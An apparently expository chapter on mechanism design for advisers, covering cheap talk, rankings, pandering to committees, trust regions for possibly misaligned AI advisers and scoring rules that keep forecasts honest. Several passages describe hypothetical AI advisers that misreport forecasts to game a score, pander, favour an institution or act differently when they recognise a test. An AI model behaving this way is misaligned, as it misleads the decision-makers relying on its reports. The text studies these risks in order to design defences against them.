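When the adviser has no ballot, its ranking affects the decision only by changing what members believe, and how much it does so depends on what they think its goals are. If members know that an adviser always favors larger grants than they do, they will discount its figures, and an adviser that expects this will inflate them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the consequences in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the starting point for most later work on cheap talk.

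### How a known bias blurs advice

Suppose the right size for a grant, as a share of the maximum, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the adviser knows it. The panel wants to award exactly that amount, while the adviser wants the award to exceed it by a fixed bias *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the award and its own ideal.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, give an example with a bias of 0.1. The adviser cannot credibly report the exact amount, because it would add 0.1 to every figure if the panel believed its reports. It can credibly report whether the amount is below or above 0.3, and the panel then awards the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the right amount is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants an award of 0.4, halfway between those two awards. It prefers 0.15 when the right amount is lower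 and 0.65 when it is higher, so it never gains by naming the wrong range.

When the bias *b* is small enough to allow two ranges, the same calculation puts the cutoff at 1/2 − 2*b*. The cutoff reaches zero when *b* is 1/4, and beyond that the panel learns nothing. Smaller biases allow more detail. With a bias of 0.05, the adviser can distinguish three ranges: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47 and 0.47 to 1. The ranges widen towards the top because the adviser has an incentive to exaggerate upwards.

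No report in these equilibria is false, so the panel loses detail but isn't deceived. There is also always an equilibrium in which the panel learns nothing. If the panel ignores every report, the adviser has no reason to make its reports informative, so the panel is right to ignore them.

### Why a ranking can be credible when a rating is not

An adviser that wants as much funding as possible for every project will rate them all as excellent, so its ratings are useless. Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that the panel may still be able to believe its ranking, because the adviser cannot move one project up without moving another down.

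Take two projects whose qualities are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The panel funds each project at its expected quality, which is 1/2 for both if it has no advice. If the adviser ranks them honestly, the expected quality is 2/3 for the project in first place and 1/3 for the other, and the panel funds them at those levels. Suppose the adviser values each project at its quality times its funding. Writing *q*₁ and *q*₂ for the qualities, it gets

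2*q*₁/3 + *q*₂/3 from ranking project 1 first, and

*q*₁/3 + 2*q*₂/3 from ranking project 2 first.

The difference is (*q*₁ − *q*₂)/3, which is positive exactly when project 1 is better. The adviser prefers full funding for both projects but still ranks them honestly.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh's general result requires that the projects look alike to the panel beforehand and that, for both the adviser and the panel, extra funding be worth at least as much on a better project as on a worse one. An adviser that cares only about the total amount awarded only barely meets the second condition. In the example, the total is 1 whichever project it ranks first, so it has no reason to prefer honesty or lying, and even a small interest in one of the projects would determine its ranking.

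Longer rankings are more informative. Among *N* such projects, the one ranked *j*th from the bottom has an expected quality of *j*/(*N* + 1). Before any ranking, the standard deviation of a project's quality is 0.29. After an honest ranking, it is 0.15 for the middle project of nine and 0.05 for the middle project of 99. A long enough ranking reveals almost everything the adviser knows about each project. This holds only if the qualities are independent. If a weak year lowers the quality of all the projects, the ranking looks the same as in a strong year.

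Favouritism is a more serious problem. Suppose the adviser gives project 1 three times the weight of project 2, and the qualities are 0.3 for project 1 and 0.6 for project 2. If the panel takes the ranking at face value, the adviser's payoff from an honest report is 3 × 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.7. Its payoff from ranking project 1 first is 3 × 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.8, so the adviser misreports.

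A panel that knows about the favouritism will discount the ranking, and the adviser will then adjust to the discount. Chakraborty and Harbaugh report that with two projects and an adviser of this type, an equilibrium with an informative ranking exists however strong the favouritism. In this example, the adviser ranks project 2 first only if it is about 8.3 times as good as project 1. This happens 6% of the time, and the panel then funds project 2 at 0.67 and project 1 at 0.04. The rest of the time, the adviser ranks project 1 first, and the panel funds project 1 at 0.53 and project 2 at 0.49, almost as if it had no advice. So a threefold preference already makes the usual ranking nearly useless, although the rare ranking against the adviser's preference is very informative.

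If an adviser favours one group over another, its comparisons within each group are still more reliable than its comparisons between groups. If the panel knows that the adviser favours applicants from one university but has no favourites among them, it can still trust the order in which the adviser ranks those applicants.

An adviser can also gain by leaving out part of the ranking. Suppose the panel funds every project with an expected quality above 0.6. Three ranked projects have expected qualities of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the panel funds only the first. If the adviser names the top two without saying which is better, each has an expected quality of 5/8 and the panel funds both. Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest this is why some elite schools withhold grades from employers. A panel can respond by requiring a strict order. If it takes that order at face value, the adviser does best by reporting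 the true order.

The panel's own information can bring back the adviser's incentive to lie. If members interview applicants themselves, the adviser may expect a strong applicant to win funding on the interview alone. It can then rank a weaker applicant higher, so that both are funded.

### Pandering to a panel that can decline everything

Panels usually know something about their options beforehand and can usually reject them all. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2010), in *Pandering to Persuade*, showed that an adviser may then report a false first choice even if it agrees with the panel about which project is better. In their setting, the adviser and the panel get the same benefit from any project the panel funds. If the panel funds nothing, the panel keeps something of value, such as the money, while the adviser gets nothing.

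In their example, the benefit of project one is equally likely to be anything from 1/3 to 4/3, and the benefit of project two anything from 0 to 1, so project one looks better at the outset. If the adviser always names the better project, the expected benefit is 0.91 when it names project one and 0.78 when it names project two. A panel that values keeping the money at less than 0.78 accepts either recommendation, so the adviser can be honest without risking a rejection.

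Suppose the panel values the money at 0.80. It would now reject an honest recommendation of project two, so the adviser has a reason to recommend project one even when project two is better. In the best equilibrium for both sides, the panel always accepts project one and accepts project two five times out of six. The adviser recommends project two only if its benefit is more than 1.2 times that of project one. This raises the expected benefit of a recommended project two to exactly 0.80, so the panel is willing to accept it. If the benefits are 0.7 for project one and 0.8 for project two, the adviser recommends project one, and both sides get the worse project.

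Che and colleagues show that a panel following a definite rule can behave in the same way as one that rejects recommendations at random. This happens if the adviser is slightly unsure how much the panel values the money, so the panel's answer is a matter of chance only from the adviser's point of view.

In this example, pandering at first reduces the panel's expected benefit only slightly. Without advice, the panel would fund project one, for an expected benefit of 0.833. The pandering adviser raises this to 0.878, and it would be 0.883 if the adviser always named the better project and the panel always accepted. The loss grows as keeping the money becomes more valuable. When keeping the money is worth 0.85, the adviser names project two only if it is 1.65 times as good as project one, and the panel's expected benefit drops to 0.859, so the panel is worse off even though its alternative has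 improved. Above 0.86, the panel keeps the money whatever the adviser recommends.

One remedy Che and colleagues consider is for the panel to commit to accepting whatever the adviser recommends, which removes the reason to pander. They prove that this is better for the panel than any equilibrium in which it keeps its veto and the adviser influences it. The commitment is hard to keep, because the panel will sometimes want to overrule the adviser. It also relies on the two sides agreeing about the projects. An adviser that wanted every project fully funded, as in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's setting, would use the commitment to fund them all.

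The panel could instead make its alternative less attractive, for example by agreeing to return unspent money. It could also choose not to look at whatever makes one project seem better, since there is no pandering between projects that look identical. With an AI adviser, the operator could also keep the panel's earlier discussions out of the system's input, because the system can pander only if it can identify which project the panel favours. This would help less if the system could infer the panel's view from the applications.

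### A laboratory test with human advisers

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested these predictions on 80 undergraduates at Indiana University in 2011. Each of the four sessions had ten "consultants" and ten "clients". In every round, a consultant learned which of two projects, A or B, was good and recommended one of them to a client. The client could instead choose an alternative worth a random amount between $0 and $10, which the consultant could not see. A good project was normally worth $10 to the client, and a bad one was worth nothing. The consultant earned money only if the client chose A or B.

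Each session had four treatments of ten rounds, and every client met every consultant once per treatment. The table shows the results for the last five rounds of each treatment.

| Treatment | Recommended A when B was better | Recommended B when A was better | Clients accepted A | Clients accepted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant earns $8 from either project | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Consultant earns $10 from A, $5 from B | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
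| Client does not know which of these pay schemes applies | 56% if A pays more, 13% if pay is equal | 19% if A pays more, 51% if pay is equal | 52% | 72% |
| Consultant earns $8 from either, but a good B is worth only $5 to the client | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

With equal pay, clients accepted 79% of recommendations. Without advice, a client who cared only about expected earnings would have chosen a project about half the time, so honest advice helped the consultants as well. In the last treatment, consultants pandered to clients. They had no financial reason to prefer A, but falsely recommended it in 62% of the rounds in which B was better.

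In the third treatment, clients distrusted recommendations of A, so even consultants with equal pay falsely recommended B about half the time to avoid suspicion. An AI adviser whose goal was to get its advice accepted would face the same pressure if the panel thought its maker might own a stake in project A, even if the maker had none. Disclosing the adviser's incentives removes this pressure but does not by itself reduce pandering.

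Clients discounted advice too heavily when they knew the consultant was biased. When A paid the consultant more, a recommendation of A was still right 68% of the time, so clients should have accepted it whenever their alternative was worth less than $6.80. Under this rule they would have accepted about 68% of the time, but they accepted 45% of the time. Risk aversion may explain part of the gap. Based on the last five rounds of each treatment, clients earned $27.42 on average. They would have earned $20 if they had ignored all advice, and $37.50 if every consultant had been honest and they had responded optimally.

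Consultants' lying changed in the predicted direction in all four sessions. Chung and Harbaugh cautiously treated each session as a single observation, so with four sessions their main test could not give a *p*-value below 1/16. The treatments also came in the same order each time, so some of the differences may be due to practice. How far the numbers apply to AI systems is uncertain, partly because many of the students playing consultants seemed reluctant to lie, and whether an AI adviser is similarly reluctant depends on its training. Of the 40 consultants, seven lied at least 80% of the time when it paid, and eight lied less than 20% of the time.

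### Persuading a majority

A kind of persuasion that would not work on a single decision-maker can work on a committee that votes. Suppose a reform would make one of three members worse off by 3 and the other two better off by 1 each. The members do not know who would lose, and each is equally likely to be the loser. Each therefore expects (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −1/3, and all three vote against the reform.

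The adviser knows who would lose and wants the reform to pass, so it truthfully names the loser. The other two members then know they will gain, and they pass the reform by two votes to one. This happens whoever the loser is, so the reform always passes. Before the adviser reports, each member's expected loss is therefore 1/3.

The members have good reason to believe the adviser, since it gets the reform passed whichever member it names, so it gains nothing by lying. As with a ranking of projects, bad news for one member is good news for the others. The report is true, so it is not manipulation in the sense used here, and checking the adviser's accuracy would reveal no fault.

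Majority preferences can run in a circle, as they did on the foundation's three-member panel. Keith Schnakenberg proved in *Expert Advice to a Voting Body* (2015) that every voting rule that allows such cycles also allows an expert to persuade voters in a way that leaves all of them worse off on average.

Requiring unanimity solves the problem in the example. The named loser votes against the reform, so it fails and each member gets 0, instead of the expected −1/3 under majority rule. No other report could make the reform pass, because the members' gains and losses always add up to −1, so they can never all expect to gain.

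Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara found another advantage of demanding rules in *Persuading Voters* (2016). They studied a politician who cannot lie but chooses what kind of public evidence voters will see. Under simple majority rule, the politician can leave most voters worse off by designing the evidence to win over different majorities. Under some conditions, a majority of voters would prefer a stricter rule because the politician must then provide more informative evidence.

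A hypothetical example shows how a stricter voting rule can help. An adviser's maker chooses a test for a project that has a 30% chance of being good. Two committee members will approve the project if they are at least 50% sure it is good, and the third needs to be 75% sure. Under majority rule, the maker chooses a test that every good project passes and that three in seven bad ones also pass. A project that passes is then 50% likely to be good, and the committee approves 60% of projects. Under unanimity, the maker must tighten the test so that only one in seven bad projects passes. The committee then approves 40% of projects, and three-quarters of those are good. A member who gains 1 from an approved good project and loses 1 from an approved bad one expects 0 under majority rule and 0.2 under unanimity.

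But unanimity gives power to an adviser that opposes change. Suppose that under a different reform one member loses 1 and the other two gain 2 each. If no one knows who will lose, each member expects to gain 1, and all three vote for it. An adviser can stop the reform by naming the loser, who then vetoes it. Under majority rule the reform would still pass.

Sharing the gains and losses equally works in both cases. Each member gets −1/3 from the first reform and 1 from the second, whoever the adviser names, so all three vote against the first and for the second. Sharing is practical when the stakes are budgets that departments can divide, but not when someone would lose a job or a laboratory.

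Voting on several reforms together can also help. If three reforms like the first each have a different loser, a majority passes each one when they are voted on separately. As a package, each member loses 3 from one reform and gains 1 from each of the other two, a net loss of 1, so everyone rejects it. Voting on them together doesn't help if the same member loses each time.

Finally, the committee could ask only for a reform's total effect, not its effect on each member. This is easier to enforce with an AI system than with a human expert, because the operator can restrict what the system reports. The restriction fails if members can question the system privately, since each has a reason to ask whether the reform would hurt them.

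### Limiting how far a report can move a decision

The models so far assume that the panel knows the adviser's goals, or at least what they might be, but with an AI system it may not. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) look for the best decision rule when the adviser may be misaligned in some unknown way. The adviser reports a belief, such as the probability that a project will succeed. With a known probability *α*, the adviser is aligned and reports its real belief. Otherwise it may report anything, and the decision-maker prepares for the worst case, an adviser that tries to do as much damage as possible.

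They prove that an optimal rule can always take the form of a trust region, a set of beliefs that the decision-maker accepts as reported. If a report falls outside the region, the decision-maker replaces it with the belief on the region's edge whose best action would do least badly if the report were true.

When the question has a yes-or-no answer, the region is an interval and the rule clips extreme reports. Suppose a foundation must estimate the probability that a project will succeed, its loss is the squared error, and an aligned adviser's belief is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Solving Dworczak and Smolin's equations for this case gives the following intervals.

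| Probability that the adviser is aligned | Reports taken at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None; the foundation keeps its own estimate of 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.08 to 0.92 |

If the adviser has a 90% chance of being aligned, the foundation treats a report of 0.95 as 0.76 and a report of 0.05 as 0.24. These limits are the adviser's average belief when it makes an extreme report. A misaligned adviser that believes the probability is above 0.5 does the most damage by reporting a very low one. About 81% of reports below 0.24 then come from an aligned adviser, whose average belief is 0.12, and 19% come from a misaligned one, whose average belief is 0.75, which gives an overall average of 0.24. Clipping is therefore also the foundation's best response to an adviser that behaves this way, so the foundation does not have to commit to the rule in advance.

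Clipping disappears when a decision-maker with no private information has only two possible actions. Apart from borderline cases, the best rule is then to trust every report or none. Suppose an honest assessment would put the value of funding a project at +6 or −2 compared with rejecting it, with equal probability. Funding it without advice is worth 2 on average. Following the adviser is worth 3 if it is aligned and −1 if it reverses every report, so the decision-maker should follow it only if

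3*α* − (1 − *α*) > 2,

which means that *α* must exceed 3/4.

When a question has more than two possible answers, an adviser can be useful even if it is probably misaligned. Suppose that one of ten proposals is the best, that each is equally likely to be the best, and that an aligned adviser knows which one it is. If *α*, the probability that the adviser is aligned, is 0.2, the adviser names the best proposal at least 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. A misaligned adviser can make the recommendation useless only if *α* is 0.1 or less, because it can then name the best proposal just often enough that every proposal remains equally likely to be the best. For a yes-or-no question, the limit is 0.5.

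The rule requires the decision-maker to know how likely the adviser is to be aligned and how its honest beliefs would be distributed, and a panel is unlikely to know either with much precision. The theory also concerns one decision-maker, and its proofs do not cover a vote among members whose different stakes would give them different trust regions. Clipping would not have stopped the harmful reform, because the adviser in that example reported the truth.

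### When members revise their own rankings

Two papers from 2026 model a voting panel advised by an AI system that makes mistakes but has no aims of its own. In *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, Karge, Ferguson and colleagues assume that one option is objectively correct and that each member first ranks the options independently. The members then see the AI system's ranking and revise their own at the same time, each replacing their first choice with the system's with probability *π* and otherwise keeping it. The option with the most first places wins, and the rest of each ranking has no effect.

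Copying makes the members' mistakes less independent. A large panel can usually outvote scattered errors, but when the AI system is wrong, everyone who copies it makes the same error. Karge and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability that the correct option wins. In one example, 50 members choose among three options, and on average a member's probability of putting the correct option first is 0.3 higher than for either wrong one. Without the AI system, the bound is 0.789. If the system is right only 20% of the time and each member copies it with probability 0.1, the bound falls to 0.159.

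This bound can only show harm, because it falls as copying increases even if the system is always right. Karge and colleagues attribute this to the voting result they borrowed. That result comes from approval voting, in which a voter may support several options, and it allows for an influential source that backs the wrong options along with the right one.

In *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, Karge, Ferguson and colleagues derive a new bound in which the system, like each member, backs just one option. For the same panel and a system that is right 80% of the time, 5% copying raises the guarantee from 0.789 to 0.827. The guarantee then falls to 0.818 at 10% copying and 0.782 at 15%, which is below the guarantee for the panel alone.

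The guarantee is a lower bound on the probability of success, so it can change even when the actual probability barely does. If the margin of 0.3 comes from members who choose the correct option 53% of the time and each wrong one 23% of the time, a panel of 50 succeeds about 99% of the time without help, and 5% copying makes almost no difference. For small committees, the bound is often uninformative. With five members, three options and a margin of 0.3, it is below zero even without the AI system.

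The probability is easier to calculate directly for a small committee. Suppose three members choose between two options by majority, the AI system is right 80% of the time, and each member copies its recommendation with probability 0.3.

| Accuracy of each member alone | Majority without the AI system | Majority after copying |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 72.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 92.7% |

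The system makes the weakest committee more accurate and the strongest one less accurate. The committee in the middle row ends up more accurate than both the system and its own unaided majority.

These figures assume that the system's mistakes are accidental, but a manipulating adviser would choose when to be wrong. If each member is right 60% of the time on their own, the wrong option wins 19% of the time when the adviser backs the correct one and 62% of the time when it backs the wrong one. The adviser's influence, measured as the difference between these rates, is 43 percentage points, even though it has no vote and each member ignores it 70% of the time.

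If members form their own rankings first, as Karge and colleagues assume, a committee can also measure this influence. It can record members' choices before and after they see the advice, then count how many votes moved towards the adviser's choice and how often those changes altered the winner.

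## Rewarding an adviser by how the chosen option turns out

A foundation that finds out how its projects turn out could reward its adviser for accurately forecasting each proposal's probability of success, with the adviser ranking the proposals by those forecasts. If the foundation funded every proposal, it could use the quadratic score from earlier, 1 − (*x* − *q*)² for a forecast *q* and a result *x* of 1 or 0. Misreporting a probability then lowers the adviser's score, on average, by the square of the gap between its forecast and its own estimate, so it does best to forecast honestly, and its ranking is honest too. Researchers also use proper scoring rules to assess AI systems. Wu (2025) develops them as a benchmark for properties such as calibration, meaning that events a system calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

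Most committees can't fund everything, so they see results only for the options they took.

### Forecasts that decide what the committee tests

Suppose the foundation can fund one of two proposals, A and B. The adviser believes A would succeed with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. The foundation funds the proposal with the higher forecast and scores the adviser only on that proposal.

If the adviser forecasts honestly, A wins the grant and the adviser's expected score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. If the adviser instead reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, B wins and the expected score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The misreport raises the adviser's expected score but cuts the foundation's chance of a success from 60% to 10%.

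The adviser's record would look excellent. Over many such decisions, about one funded project in ten would succeed, just as it forecast. Nobody tests the false forecast about A, because A never goes ahead. The score alone gives the adviser a reason to lie, even if it has no interest in B.

This happens because the quadratic score rewards predictability. An honest forecast earns least when the probability of success is 0.5 and most when either success or failure is nearly certain. A proposal with a 5% chance of success is worth 0.95 to the adviser, while one with a 90% chance is worth only 0.91. With two proposals, the adviser gains by getting the worse one funded whenever their chances of success add up to less than 1. This would usually be true for a funder of ambitious research, where most projects fail.

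Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) shows that no symmetric score can reliably get the best option for a committee that always takes the top-ranked one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) restates this result for AI systems that make predictions. A symmetric score treats success and failure alike, so a forecast of 0.9 followed by a success gets the same score as a forecast of 0.1 followed by a failure. An honest adviser therefore expects the same score from an option with a 10% chance of success as from one with a 90% chance, and a lower score from one with a 60% chance.

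They also proved that if the committee's choice involves no randomness, no score, symmetric or not, can make a fully honest report the adviser's only best one. As long as A stays on top in the example, the adviser can report 0.1, 0.3 or 0.59 for B and earn the same. The committee can at most secure an honest forecast for the option it takes. The adviser has no reward for ranking the other options honestly, which becomes a problem if the winning applicant withdraws and the foundation turns to the runner-up.

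### Choosing at random

If the committee draws its choice at random and gives every option some chance, any of the adviser's forecasts might be tested. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, proved that the committee can then score the adviser so that the adviser does best only by reporting honestly on every option. In the simplest version, the committee takes an ordinary proper score and divides it by the probability it gave to drawing the chosen option.

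Suppose the foundation funds the top-ranked proposal with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If the adviser forecasts honestly, its expected score is

0.9 × (0.76/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.91/0.1) = 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67.

The probabilities cancel, so the ranking no longer affects the expected score. A false forecast incurs a penalty equal to its squared error, whichever proposal it favours. Reporting 0.05 for A now incurs a penalty of 0.55², or about 0.30. The smallest penalty for bringing B level with A is 0.125, from reporting 0.35 for both, and the adviser gains nothing in return.

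This makes the foundation's decisions worse. Its expected success falls from 0.60 to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, because one time in ten it funds a proposal that it has good reason to think will fail. In those cases it also multiplies the adviser's score by ten, which makes the score very noisy. Giving the lower-ranked proposal a smaller chance improves the decisions but makes the score noisier.

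| Chance of funding the lower-ranked proposal | Expected success | Its score is multiplied by | Standard deviation of an honest adviser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 0.595 | 100 | 9.3 |

With a 10% chance, it takes about 300 decisions for the standard error of the average score to fall to 0.15, half the amount by which the false forecast for A lowers that average. A panel that makes a few dozen awards a year would need a decade to make that many decisions. The foundation can reduce this noise by using penalties of −(*x* − *q*)² instead of scores that start from 1. The adviser's incentives stay the same, but the standard deviation drops to 0.8, and about 28 decisions are enough.

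Chen and Kash also describe a rule that avoids the large multipliers. The committee draws each option with a probability proportional to its forecast, so A wins six times out of seven. If *s* is the sum of the forecasts and *t* the sum of their squares, the adviser gets 2*s* − *t* after a success and −*t* after a failure, here 1.03 or −0.37. A false forecast again lowers the adviser's expected reward by its squared error. Expected success is 0.53, slightly below the 0.55 of the previous scheme, but it is much lower when there are many weak options. With one proposal at 0.6 and nine at 0.1, the best proposal wins only 40% of the time and expected success is 0.30.

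Both schemes depend on the committee accepting the draw. If members would overrule it whenever it selected B, B has no real chance and the adviser has the original incentive to lie again. A public funder might find it hard to explain to A's applicants why it gave the money to a proposal it expected to fail. It could limit the draw to proposals above a quality threshold, but the members would have to apply the threshold themselves, because if the adviser's forecasts decided which proposals passed, the adviser could gain by keeping some out.

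Some experimental evidence suggests that learning systems respond to these incentives. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated simple programs that advised on which of two urns to open. Each urn was either good or bad, and each program received private clues about them. The programs reported probabilities in turn and learned by trial and error to raise their own scores. When the simulated decision-maker chose at random and reweighted the scores, the programs quickly learned to report accurately. When it always took the option with the higher final forecast, they developed manipulative behaviour without being programmed to deceive, although the decisions were often still surprisingly good. These programs were far simpler than language models, and they trained directly on their scores, which a committee's adviser may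 never do.

### Giving the adviser a share of the result

A committee that is unwilling to choose at random can still get honest advice about which option is best. The simplest method is to give the adviser one point if the chosen option succeeds. Recommending A then earns 0.6 points on average and recommending B earns 0.1, so the adviser ranks A first. But its forecast affects its reward only by determining which option is chosen, so it could claim that A is 99% certain to succeed without losing any points.

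The foundation can also get an honest forecast by paying the quadratic score on top of the point for success. Recommending A is then worth 0.76 + 0.60 = 1.36 and recommending B 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01, while a false forecast for the funded proposal still lowers the score by its squared error. Any bonus for success above 0.3 restores the honest order in this example, and a bonus of one point does so for every pair of probabilities.

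Othman and Sandholm had already proposed a score of this kind. It pays 2*q* − *q*² after a success and −*q*² after a failure. This equals the quadratic score with the bonus, minus one point in every case. An honest forecast of *p* earns *p*² on average, or 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B. Their result about symmetric scores does not apply to this score because it treats success and failure differently.

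| Reward | Expected if A is on top | Most it can expect with B on top | What the adviser has reason to report honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score on the funded proposal | 0.76 | 0.91 | Only the forecast for the proposal it gets funded |
| One point per success | 0.60 | 0.10 | Which proposal is best |
| Quadratic score plus one point per success | 1.36 | 1.01 | The best proposal and its probability |
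| Random choice (90/10) with reweighted scores | 1.67 | 1.55 | Every probability |

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer determined the limits of this approach in 2020. In their setting, the adviser recommends an option and predicts what will happen if the committee takes it. The committee follows the recommendation, observes the outcome and rewards the adviser by a formula they call a decision scoring rule. The rule is proper if the adviser maximizes its expected reward by recommending the option it believes is best for the committee and honestly predicting the outcome.

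Such a rule is like a sale of shares in the project. Each share pays 1 if the project succeeds, and the price rises steadily, reaching *s*/2 after *s* shares. An adviser that gives the project a 60% chance buys until the price reaches 0.6, so the size of its purchase reveals its forecast. It ends up with 1.2 shares at a total cost of 0.36. Its expected profit is 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36, the same as it earns under Othman and Sandholm's score. For B it would buy 0.2 shares and expect a profit of 0.01. Because the price list is the same for every project, the adviser makes the most money by recommending the best one.

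The adviser's reward must also rise with the committee's own result. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) gives the general argument, in a single theorem that covers scoring rules and many other mechanisms. For any fixed report, the adviser's expected reward is a straight line when plotted against its true belief. Honesty is optimal if the honest report's line is the highest at every belief. The rewards for honesty then form a convex curve, and each report's line touches it from below. Here the adviser also chooses the option, so the curve must rise with the option's value to the committee. The lines that touch it then slope upwards, so the adviser gets a larger reward when the project does better. The quadratic score doesn't meet this condition, because after a forecast of 0.1 the adviser's reward is 0.99 if the project fails and 0.19 if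 it succeeds.

The committee has to give up rewarding the adviser for predicting anything beyond a project's expected value. Suppose a project's result can be worth 0, 1 or 2. Proposal C is certain to be worth 1, while D is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. If the formula gave a higher reward for an honest prediction about C than for one about D, the adviser would still recommend C if its value fell to 0.99, and the committee would get the worse project. The formula must therefore give the same reward for all projects with the same expected value, so it can't reward the adviser for saying whether a project's result is certain, like C's, or uncertain, like D's. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, apart from the recommendation itself, the committee can strictly reward only an honest statement of the recommended option's expected value.

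A foundation that cares about risk or side effects can include them in its measure of the result. It might subtract 3 for a project that harms patients, and the adviser would then take that harm into account. But the adviser would still report one combined number, so the panel could not tell whether a low number meant a weak project or a promising one that might be dangerous. The members also have to agree on the measure in advance. If they choose publications because those are easy to count, they give the adviser an incentive to increase publications.

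These limits apply to one adviser and a committee that always follows its advice. Chen, Kash and Ruberry reached a similar positive result for a single expert who recommends an action. They showed that a decision-maker can elicit the action it most prefers under a broad class of preferences, including a simple preference for the highest expected value.

### Advisers with a stake in the decision

Suppose that, besides its score, the adviser also gains from seeing B funded, perhaps because its instructions favour the institution that submitted B. Under Othman and Sandholm's score, recommending A is worth 0.35 points more than recommending B. If the outside gain is worth less than that, the adviser still recommends A. Otherwise it lies and recommends B. The foundation could multiply every score by ten, which would raise the limit to 3.5 points, or subtract the value of the gain from the adviser's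 score whenever the foundation funds B.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) turned such subtractions into a general method. In one example, a mayor must decide whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast probability of rain is above 0.5, a booking is worth 0.1 points to the forecaster, and the forecaster believes the probability is 0.4. Under the quadratic score, a forecast just above 0.5 lowers the forecaster's expected score by slightly more than 0.01 but secures the booking, worth 0.1. The forecaster would exaggerate for any belief between 0.18 and 0.5.

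Boutilier's compensation rules pay a proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the decision. Here the mayor would pay the quadratic score and deduct 0.1 whenever the hall gets the booking. The deduction cancels the forecaster's private gain, so only the proper score influences the report. Boutilier proved that every proper compensation rule has this form. The forecaster doesn't need to know how the mayor decides, as long as the mayor promises to make the deduction that matches the decision. Keeping the policy secret without making a deduction weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it.

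The deductions can leave an expert worse off than if it had not taken part, so Boutilier also calculates how much more the decision-maker must pay to persuade it to take part. This is less of a problem with an AI adviser, because the operator can simply run it, although its maker might refuse to supply it on those terms.

The method mainly requires the decision-maker to know what each decision is worth to the expert. Boutilier shows that small errors in these values have limited effect. If the mayor knows each value only to within a range of width *δ*, the forecaster can gain at most 2*δ* by lying, or *δ* if the mayor always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. With *δ* = 0.02 and the quadratic score, the forecast can be off by at most 0.2, or 0.14 if the mayor uses a consistent point. The error changes the mayor's decision only if it moves the forecast across 0.5, and close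 to that point the two choices are almost equally good.

Boutilier assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision. The mayor finds out whether it rained whichever option is chosen, but a foundation that funds B never finds out how A would have done. The foundation would have to combine the deduction with a reward that works when only the funded project has a result, such as a share in its success. The deduction still cancels the outside gain exactly if the foundation knows how large the gain is.

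When the decision-maker does not know the experts' interests, no amount of money removes manipulation completely. Wüthrich, York and Parkes proved this in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* for decisions about an amount, such as how much a city should spend on flood barriers given a hurricane forecast. Suppose the city spends 10 million euros times the forecast probability, and an adviser gains 0.01 points for every extra million. By raising the forecast by *d*, the adviser gains 0.1*d* and loses *d*² under the quadratic score. The gain is larger than the loss when *d* is small enough, and the adviser does best by exaggerating by 0.05, which raises spending by 500,000 euros. If the city multiplies the score by ten, the excess falls to 50,000 euros, but no multiple brings it to zero.

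Wüthrich and colleagues show that the unavoidable distortion is proportional to the size of the outside interests divided by the payment budget. In the flood example, it also grows with the square of how strongly spending responds to the forecast, so if the city spent 20 million times the forecast, the excess would be four times as large. They propose a mechanism that concentrates payments where the decision is most sensitive to the reports. For a family of decision rules, this mechanism comes close to the best possible result. Adding advisers also helps if their total interest stays the same. Ten copies of one AI system would not meet this condition, because each copy would have the same interest and the total would be ten times as large.

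Honest reports are easier to secure if the interest comes from a rational outsider who has to bribe the advisers. With a large enough budget, the city can make a successful bribe cost more than it is worth to the outsider, so nobody offers one and the reports are honest. This result is unlikely to carry over to a company that builds a preference into its own AI system through training or instructions, because the company pays at most once, while a briber has to pay for each decision. A committee should therefore treat such a preference as the adviser's own.

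A committee can use a compensation rule only if it knows what each possible decision is worth to the adviser, in the same units as the score. The approach of Wüthrich and colleagues requires only an upper limit on the adviser's interests, but the committee must accept some distortion. A committee might estimate a human expert's interests from declared shareholdings, but an AI system's interests have no obvious monetary value. Boutilier notes that observed behaviour can narrow down an expert's interests. An operator could run an AI adviser on the same case many times, varying the reward for a correct recommendation until the adviser switched from recommending B to recommending A. The reward at that point would give an estimate of the adviser's stake in B, unless the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

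### Separating the adviser from the verdict on its advice

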